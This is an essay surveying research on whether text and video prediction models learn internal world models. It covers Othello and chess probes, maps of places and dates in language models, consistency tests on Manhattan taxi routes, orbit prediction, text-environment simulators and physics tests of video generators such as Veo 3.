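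Storing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. A network that stored discs as black and white would need two versions of the rule. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions, attended only to one player's moves.

Knowing the right coding made interventions much simpler. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding an "empty" vector to remove a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that marked which discs had just changed colour. Subtracting it shifted the predictions towards those for a board where the disc had not flipped. So the network represents some of what each move changes, as well as the resulting position.

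This history should make us careful about negative results, because a probe can fail when the researcher asked for the wrong variable. Researchers can also get a false positive by trying one coding after another until something fits, so it matters that interventions confirmed this one.

The internal board explains only part of what the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most of the remaining empty squares may be legal, so a shortcut could work. The probes also became less accurate late in the game, yet editing the internal board in late positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, which fits the later description of Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics".

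### Other networks and other rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later tested whether the finding was peculiar to one small network by training seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary language often increased errors. With 200,000 games, for example, Flan-T5 had an error rate of 21.2 per cent when trained from scratch and 45.0 per cent when first trained on text.

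Yuan and Søgaard then fitted mappings between the activations of pairs of models, after which the similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They take this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the probes provided, which is doubtful for two reasons. The scores compare models with each other and not with the true board, so they could reflect anything the models have in common. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions on roughly a quarter to a third of the moves in the random games. The study's main contribution is to show that many architectures can learn the rules from moves alone.

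In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, a move that traps a line of discs flips only the two at the ends, instead of the whole line as in standard Othello. The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards, and a network has to allow for both until it has received enough moves to identify the game.

The networks used largely the same representation for both games. Vectors from a probe trained on standard Othello could change the network's representation of the board in the variant nearly as well as vectors from the variant's own probe. Where a square's state differed between the two games, the network computed the difference separately, mainly in its fourth and fifth layers. Chawla and colleagues tested this by steering the components involved on move sequences that were legal in both games. Of the probability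 the network gave to next moves legal in only one game, 48 per cent went to standard Othello without steering, 68 per cent after steering towards the standard game and 1 per cent after steering towards the variant. Steering a similar component that was not involved in this computation had no effect.

They also trained a network on standard Othello together with a copy in which every symbol stood for a different square. The board directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. After a rotation they matched almost perfectly, at 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions given the same treatment. This shows that the representation does not depend on particular symbols. It is not evidence against the view that the network learned only surface statistics, because scrambling the symbols changes the names but not the statistics.

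In a third variant, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Random games played this way soon break the rules of standard Othello, and Chawla and colleagues expect fewer than one in 20 million to fit both sets of rules after about 12 moves. When they gave the network longer lists of moves that did fit both, probes read the standard board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent. The network had stopped tracking the variant's board in games where training had almost never rewarded it for doing so. These are small networks trained on equal mixtures of two games, so the results may not apply to a model that learns from thousands of sources.

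### Colours, places and dates

Nobody can compute the complete state of the world behind a text in ordinary language, so researchers have looked for particular quantities with known values. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied colour in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These text-only models learn to fill in hidden words or spot replaced ones instead of predicting the next token.

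Abdou and colleagues used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. Each sample has coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. They placed the colour words in identical simple sentences, recorded the models' activations, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the coordinates. They scored the map by its selectivity, which is the share of variance it explained minus the share explained when the coordinates were randomly swapped. BERT scored up to 0.76 and ELECTRA up to 0.78.

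These look like strong results until we compare them with simple counts of which words occur near which others. Abdou and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. A table of such values scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the same test. A second measure, of whether pairs of colours have similar rankings in both spaces, gave 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA on the same sentences. It also gave 0.23 for fastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the language models encode colour markedly better than the counts. These figures suggest that the advantage is small and that most of the colour structure is already available from which words occur together. The results are also correlational, because they compare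 two spaces without testing whether a model uses either.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York, and the dates of historical figures' deaths, creative works and news headlines. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

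| What the probe predicted | R² for Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|
| Location in the world | 0.911 |
| Location in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | 0.835 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.885 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.746 |

All these scores are for names the probe was not fitted on. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, and scores were generally higher for larger models.

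But a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place is in, and not where those countries are. The probe itself could learn France's average latitude and predict it for every French town, then do the same for every other country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model represents location itself by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the proportion rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model does represent location itself, and acknowledge that it could instead use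 a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity tracked location or date, and ran basic interventions on them. These interventions go further than decoding, but changing one neuron does not test whether the model uses the whole map that a probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark present maps and timelines as ingredients of a world model, not as a model of how the world changes.

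A newer probe suggests that a straight line may be too simple a description of how these models represent time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed the same place names and release dates with Llama 2-7b. It fitted several functions of the date at once, so that the years from 1950 to 2020 could lie along a curve in the model's activations, and it similarly allowed places in the United States to lie on a surface. This describes the shape of the representation more closely, but does not show that the model uses the representation.

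### The co-occurrence objection

The main objection to the map of the world is that texts mention nearby cities together. Someone who counted how often Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille appear in the same passages could probably put them in roughly the right order from north to south without knowing what a city is. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that recovered geography from such patterns, including one that found the layout of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*.

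This does not make the map unreal, since nearby cities appear together partly because they are nearby. The more serious worry is that the map is a by-product. To predict text, a model benefits from representing which names occur in similar passages. Since this correlates with distance, a probe would find a map even if the model never used location for anything. Three of the findings about places seem to answer this, but none does so fully:

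- The probes improve through the first half of the model's layers. This shows that the model's own processing matters, but some of the improvement may come from assembling names that span several tokens.
- The probes partly generalise to missing countries. This counts against a simple list of countries, but a map built from co-occurrence would also place Belgium near France.
- Larger models have more accurate maps, but they may just capture co-occurrence more accurately.

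As a direct control, researchers could test how well word counts do on the same names, as Abdou and colleagues did for colours. To test directly whether the model uses the location it encodes for a city, they could edit that location. If the model uses it, moving Lyon to the coast of Portugal should change the model's answers about the nearest sea, the time difference from Paris and the direction of Madrid.

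The same worry applies partly to Othello. A new disc always touches one already on the board, so neighbouring squares often appear close together in a list of moves. Yuan and Søgaard show examples in which the vectors most similar to a square's own belong to its neighbours, and co-occurrence alone could produce that. It could less easily produce a representation of who currently owns a square such as D5, because the owner has no symbol and can change many times. To test how well averages predict the board, Nanda and colleagues guessed the most common state of each square at each point in the game, and were right only 61.8 per cent of the time. The interventions showed that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The colour study did not test for this kind of use, and the studies of places and dates only partly tested for it.

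### Described scenes

Tehenan and colleagues tried to apply the method of the Othello studies to ordinary sentences. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small text-only model, descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. But the sentences state the relation outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above". The Othello board is a harder test, because the moves don't state the colour of the disc on each square.

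If the model represents space, the activation directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite, and the direction for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of those for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found both patterns after reducing the activations to three dimensions, where the combined directions differed from the sums by 6 degrees on average. In the full space, the difference was 67 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly 90 degrees apart, so there is some real structure, but the reduction makes it look much neater than it is.

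Tehenan and colleagues then added a direction to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3 per cent of 600 trials. It succeeded every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 per cent of the time for "right", 62 per cent for "in front of" and only 5 per cent for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this does not explain the failure with "behind".

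Even a successful edit has two possible explanations. It may have moved the object within a represented scene, or it may just have made the word "left" more likely. A question whose answer uses a different word could distinguish the two. If the edit moved the cup to the left of the book in a represented scene, the model should also output "right" when asked where the book is relative to the cup. In Othello, editing the representation of one square changed a whole set of predicted moves in line with the rules, which is much harder to explain as making one output more likely.

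The evidence is therefore strongest for the artificial games and weaker for ordinary language.

| Domain and networks | What researchers could decode | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Othello: small transformer (Li, Hopkins and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues) | State of each square, up to 99.6% accuracy | Strong: edits change the legal moves, even on unreachable boards |
| Othello: seven language models (Yuan and Søgaard) | 69–97% similarity between models, not a score against the true board | The similarity scores do not test this |
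| Two games in one network (Chawla and colleagues) | Boards under both sets of rules, if training rewards tracking both | Strong: edits change the board and the choice of rules |
| Colour: BERT and ELECTRA (Abdou and colleagues) | Colour coordinates, up to 0.76 and 0.78, against 0.70–0.72 for word counts | None: correlational |
| Places and dates: Llama-2-70b (Gurnee and Tegmark) | R² from 0.359 to 0.911 | Limited: interventions on single neurons, not on the whole map |
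| Described scenes: Llama-3.2-3B (Tehenan and colleagues) | Stated spatial relations, almost perfectly | Partial: steering works in 74.3% of trials, but may act on the word alone |

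## Where do the world models of text predictors break down?

A network can predict almost perfectly and still have an incoherent world model, because most predictions are easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

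### Two routes to the same corner

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, suggests a stricter check. Suppose the world has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another. Two histories that end in the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, and two that end in different states must differ in at least one continuation, although the difference may appear only after many steps.

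Imagine a city block with a junction at each corner. Two-way streets run along its north, east and south sides, and there is no street on the west side.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| North-west | East |
| North-east | West, south |
| South-west | East |
| South-east | West, north |

Every trip starts at the north-east corner. The trip "west" ends at the north-west corner, and "south, west" ends at the south-west corner. Both corners allow only "east" next, so checking only the next move does not distinguish them. But "east, south" is legal from the north-west corner and not from the south-west.

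A predictor whose most probable move is always legal can still fail both tests that Vafa and colleagues derive from the theorem. One example is a predictor that learned from long random trips but uses only the latest move. After "west" it predicts "east". After "east" the car may be at either eastern corner, so it gives "west" a probability of about one half, and "north" and "south" about a quarter each. After "north" or "south" it divides the probability between the two legal moves.

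The compression test compares two histories that end in the same state. "West, east" and "south, north" both end at the north-east corner, yet the predictor allows "north" after the first but not the second. The distinction test compares histories that end in different states. The predictor allows the same continuations after "west" as after "south, west", so it does not distinguish the two western corners.

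In the formal versions, a model allows a continuation if it gives every move in it more than a small probability, usually 1 per cent. Let A(h) be the set of continuations that the model allows after history h. A pair of histories passes the compression test if the model allows the same continuations after both. For the distinction test, let D be the set of continuations that are legal after h₁ but not after h₂, each cut off at the first move that makes the difference. Then

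recall = |D ∩ (A(h₁) \ A(h₂))| / |D|

Recall is the share of the true differences that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the example, A(h₁) and A(h₂) are identical, so recall is zero.

### The taxi model

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They built the training data from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. For the detour test, they replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

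| Result, in per cent | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal (rounded) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe identifies the current junction | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes with half the turns replaced | 0 | 0 | 97 |

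The first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. When detours replaced one turn in a hundred, the share of its routes that were valid fell to 69 per cent. When they replaced one in ten, it fell to 8 per cent.

This model's training data can explain its failure. The data included no car that had left the shortest route, which justified giving legal but wasteful turns a probability below 1 per cent. The same explanation does not work for the random-walk model, which trained on 91 million random trips. It handled detours well but failed the compression test for half the states. It scored 100 per cent when the test compared only the next turn, so the problem appeared only in longer continuations.

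Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This suggests that the model's errors were not just random mistakes in using an otherwise correct map.

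A next-token predictor can pass these tests. The Othello-GPT model trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression, 99 per cent on distinction precision and 100 per cent on recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0, 65 and 27 per cent. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about what the rules allow. The taxi models also did best when trained on the least purposeful trips.

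### Orbits without gravity

A model might also get every prediction right and still have learned something too narrow to use elsewhere. Kepler's ellipses give the positions of planets very accurately, but Newton's law of gravitation also applies to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens and trained a transformer on 10 million sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

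In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system of orbiting bodies consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network organises its predictions around this state, a little further training should teach it any simple function of the state. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a small amount of data. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different function of the state as the answer, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each. They then compared the copies' answers for new orbits with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The copies often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

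They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between planet and sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain distance at all. Applied to the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

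A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone may not have given the network enough information to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be worked out from their movements, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

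The experiment is evidence that this network does not generalise from small datasets as if its predictions were based on Newton's state. The network could still have a different model of orbits. A network that fitted ellipses, for example, would have a coherent model but fail a test for Newton's. The method can test only for world models that a researcher proposes.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the coordinates were split into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The token vectors start out random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and a linear probe recovered position from the token vectors with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly compute an inverse-square force.

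Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training histories so that it would learn to tolerate small errors. With a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. The reason is that, over a short time step,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives just two positions has too little data to fit an ellipse, so it needs to compute the acceleration.

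So the failure is not inherent in learning by prediction, but language models may still be prone to it, because their token vectors also start out unrelated and they can use very long histories.

### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT concluded that it works out the board with many local rules and probably has no single general procedure. One rule is roughly that if a player has moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 shift towards "belongs to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. For about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron in the later layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. They called the network's method a "bag of heuristics", but allowed that the network might also contain a more compact algorithm.

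Othello-GPT may have little choice but to work out the board using many small checks in parallel. Updating the board after every move would take up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't simply update the board it computed for the previous move. If the board after move 29 is complete only in the sixth layer, the early layers cannot use it when they process move 30, so the network has to work out much of the board again from the list of moves. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks and still has an algorithm, so these checks alone don't show that Othello-GPT lacks a world model.

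Letting a transformer write down intermediate steps partly removes this limit, because the written steps become input to the first layer. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested models that wrote such steps on state-tracking problems. It applied compression and distinction to individual neurons by measuring how much two prompts activated the same neurons, and concluded that the models had recovered the true system of states.

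The reply works as a defence of Othello-GPT's world model, because a patchwork of rules can meet the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The main risk is that a patchwork may have gaps or track only as much of the state as its training task needs.

Vafa and colleagues found signs of the second problem in 2025. They took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. In the inductive bias test, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. But training on Othello had taught the networks something useful about the board. After further training, a transformer pretrained on Othello correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

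Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for gaps in 24 chess models they had trained. Each model played against a program that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random and in 97 per cent against this adversary. All 24 models made such errors.

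A second adversary chose the moves that made a probe's reading of the board least accurate. It succeeded against the same model in 54 per cent of games, less often than random play. If the model based its predictions on the board that the probe read, moves that caused errors in the probe's reading should have caused errors in the model's predictions too. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract play no causal role in most of the models. However, they probed only the last layer, and the model could be using a board in an earlier one. In Othello-GPT, the edits that changed the model's moves were made to earlier layers.

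### Language models as simulators

These failures come from models that received only a list of actions, whereas ordinary text also often records what those actions did. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate text environments. Given the history and an agent's next action, each model had to predict the environment's response and whether the agent had completed its task.

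To test longer runs, they let agents work inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with ratios averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Next response exactly right, per cent | Consistency ratio |
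|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.87 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.60 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.60 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.05 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 48.90 | Single-turn only |

TextWorld's exact-match score understates the simulator's accuracy, because different sentences can describe the same state. Fine-tuning made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, got 77 per cent of ALFWorld responses and 73 per cent of SciWorld responses exactly right.

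The ALFWorld simulator also worked about as well with new layouts and new types of room, so it had not just memorised particular houses. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, however, the simulator had the help of a full description of the initial state, including details that might never appear in the text the agent saw.

The simulators were less reliable in open-ended environments and with agents that acted differently from GPT-4o, which produced the training data. In WebShop, the simulator has to make up search results, and its version of the shop drifts away from the real one. Starting it with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on a mixture of agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. This resembles the taxi result,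 where more varied training trips made the model more robust to detours.

The consistency ratio can also hide errors. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50 per cent of tasks inside the simulator but in only 37 per cent when the same actions were replayed in the real environment, so at least a quarter of its simulated successes were false. Its ratio was still 0.99, because the ratio compares the replayed success rate with the agent's success rate when it acts there directly, which also happened to be 37 per cent.

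An imperfect simulator can still be useful. In the revised version of the study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that letting GPT-4o check purchases in the simulator before making them raised its success in WebShop by 5.5 per cent. These results are compatible with the taxi study, because a simulator can be accurate along the paths that agents usually take and incoherent elsewhere. A compression test would be easy to add. Opening the fridge and then switching on the lamp should leave the kitchen in the same state as doing these in the opposite order, so the simulator should give the same responses to whatever comes next.

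### What outputs can reveal

The taxi study shows why probing is not enough. A probe of the shortest-route model identified the car's current junction 91 per cent of the time. The compression test checks whether the current state alone determines the model's predictions, and the model passed it for only 10 per cent of states. The activations contained the car's location, but the predictions also depended on irrelevant details of how the car had got there. When a model fails this test, interventions are still needed to find out what else its predictions depend on.

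A researcher who knows the true state can detect an incoherent world model from a network's text outputs, without pictures or access to its activations. The model is incoherent if two histories lead to the same state but the network allows different continuations after each. Passing this test is weaker evidence of coherence, because nobody can try every pair of histories. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair, so their compression scores are upper limits. The scores also depend on the probability threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed. Balogh and Jelasity avoid choosing a threshold by checking only the move that the model makes.

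Vafa and colleagues also applied the method to chatbots, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then gave it pairs of different statements that left the same seating arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each. The answers should have matched, but GPT-4 passed this compression test only 21 per cent of the time. The test revealed the inconsistency through text alone, though GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do much better.

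Ordinary next-token training has no term that directly rewards this kind of consistency. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add one in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* by training a network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. The current state then has to contain the information needed to predict the next one, as a record of the board would. They report more compact representations and better planning than with next-token training alone.

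## Do video predictors get the future right?

The closest video counterpart to Othello-GPT learned Go. Ren, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VideoWorld*, turned about 10 million games on a 9 × 9 board into sequences of pictures and trained a transformer to predict the next picture. An encoder turned each picture into tokens, so the transformer was trained to predict the next token. The transformer received no rules or list of moves. A small separate network, trained on a few videos with labelled moves, compared the current picture with the predicted one to identify the move.

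Ren and colleagues also trained a network of the same size, 300 million parameters, on the lists of moves. KataGo, a very strong Go program, supplied the "best" moves.

| Training data | Legal moves, per cent | Best move chosen, per cent | Playing strength (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of moves | 99.8 | 87.2 | 2308 |
| Video | 99.6 | 58.9 | 1998 |
| Video plus codes for upcoming changes | 99.7 | 88.1 | 2317 |

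A version of KataGo tuned to the level of a human 5-dan player, which is a strong one, scored 2253.

Plain video did much worse than symbols here, although the pictures contained everything that the lists did. Ren and colleagues attributed this to the format, since a list gives a move in a few tokens while a picture spreads it over many. They therefore trained another network to compress the changes over the next five moves into a few codes, and had the transformer predict these codes along with the picture. With this change, video did as well as symbols. The transformer depended on the codes. In a smaller version, replacing the code for the next move with a random one cut the share of best moves from 80.9 to 42.1 per cent.

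The near-perfect legality is less impressive than it looks, because almost every empty point in Go is a legal move and the picture shows which points are empty. Othello-GPT had to work out its board from the moves. The playing strength is better evidence, but much of it came from KataGo, which had replaced the moves in the human games with its own choices. When the smaller network trained on the moves people had actually played, it found the best move only 34.8 per cent of the time.

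The networks did worse on pictures that look less like diagrams. In a simulated robot task, a network trained on plain video pushed a block correctly in 17.3 per cent of trials. A network with codes succeeded in 56.2 per cent, and a network that also learned from labelled actions succeeded in 75.4 per cent. *VideoWorld 2* (2026), the follow-up, reports that the original model made motion errors in unfamiliar surroundings because it did not separate movement from appearance well.

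### What Veo 3 can do without being trained for it

Commercial generators learn from far more varied footage. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 pictures with instructions and examined the 18,384 eight-second videos it generated. They tried 62 tasks informally and took careful measurements on seven. The videos showed plausible buoyancy and air resistance, and objects being taken off a pile in an order that made physical sense. Veo 3 could also outline the objects in a photograph without being trained to do so.

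In the best-known test, Veo 3 had to slide a red circle along a maze's path to a green one without crossing a wall. On 5 × 5 grids it solved 78 per cent of mazes within ten attempts, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 per cent. Ten attempts is generous, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of success on each independent attempt would also solve about 78 per cent.

The evidence about physics is weaker than the evidence about mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues made twelve clips for each informal task, judged them by eye, and took any success as a sign that the model has the ability. These clips show that Veo 3 can draw a floating object, but none of the seven measured tasks tested whether it makes objects float or sink when they should.

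A language model rewrites the user's instructions before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the video model solved those.

### Balls in a simulator

Nobody outside Google knows exactly which clips Veo 3 trained on, so its successes could be close copies. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos. They describe a video that obeys the laws of mechanics with two equations:

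zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δF(zₜ) and Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here z is the state of the scene, F is the law that changes it, δ is the time between frames, and R renders the state as an image I. For a ball rolling at a constant speed, z holds its position and velocity. At each frame, F adds δ times the velocity to the position and keeps the velocity the same. The network gets only the images. Kang and colleagues gave it the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocity, and measured how far the ball's velocity in the generated frames was from the true one.

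A network with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the test balls' sizes and speeds were within the training range. This was close to the floor of 0.010, the error from measuring velocities in the simulator's own videos. When sizes and speeds were outside the range, the network's error rose to 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

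Instead of following the law, the networks showed what Kang and colleagues call "case-based" behaviour, meaning that they copied the closest training example. Kang and colleagues trained one network on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), with nothing in between. Given a ball at a middling speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until the clip resembled one of the two groups. Another network was trained on fast balls rolling in both directions. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and roll to the left, presumably because a ball that hardly moves in three frames looks a bit like both kinds of training clip.

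The researchers also tested which features determine the training examples a network treats as closest to a new input. In all 1,400 tests, a network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball immediately after the given frames, and a blue ball into a square. Tests of other feature pairs showed that colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. Although the training videos contained no red squares, every object in them kept its shape throughout. A network that had learned this as a rule would have kept the red square's shape.

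The models did better when the test recombined familiar things. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which makes 70 combinations. As with the taxi routes, more variety in training helped a great deal. People judged 67 per cent of the model's videos of unfamiliar combinations to be physically wrong when it had trained on six combinations, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues also found that models handled unfamiliar speeds fairly well if the gap in the training range was narrow.

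The study establishes that near-perfect prediction on familiar cases is no evidence that a network has learned a general law. I don't think it proves that video cannot teach mechanics. The networks had at most 456 million parameters and trained on a very narrow set of scenes, and the text-trained networks in the previous section failed in similar ways on unfamiliar cases.

### Realism and physics

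Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested commercial and research generators on real footage. They filmed each of 66 events twice, from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck in the middle of the row, so only half the dominoes should fall. The models received the opening seconds or a single frame, usually with a description that did not reveal the outcome, and generated the next five seconds.

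The score, Physics-IQ, combines four comparisons with the real footage, covering where things move, when, how much, and how far the pixels differ. The simplest is the overlap between the regions of movement, M:

overlap = |M_real ∩ M_generated| / |M_real ∪ M_generated|

If 100 pixels change in the real video, 80 in the generated one and 60 in both, then 120 change in at least one, and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Two real recordings of the same event reached only 0.678, because events such as falling dominoes never repeat exactly. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the combined score so that a second real recording would get 100.

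The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated clip out of a pair, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 77.3 per cent for VideoPoet. Runway Gen 3 also produced convincing frames that didn't follow physics. Shown a burning match on its way into a glass of water, it generated a video in which a candle appeared and the match lit it.

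These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the score has faults. Sora often cut to another camera angle, which ruins the overlap even when the physics is right. A model also loses points for producing a possible future that differs from the filmed one. With only eight models, we can't infer much about the general relationship between realism and physical accuracy from the lack of a significant correlation. Sora does show, though, that a model can produce realistic video that is not very physically accurate.

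### One small change, two futures

Luo and colleagues' Flip Test avoids most of these problems by scoring only the outcome. They argue that earlier tests, which score one video at a time, would not detect a model that generates the same convincing video for two scenes with opposite futures. They built 1,680 first frames, 600 of which form 300 minimal pairs, which are nearly identical frames whose correct futures are opposite. Half the pairs come from a physics simulator and half from what they call real scenes, although only 59 of the 300 frames in that half come from footage they filmed. The rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills.

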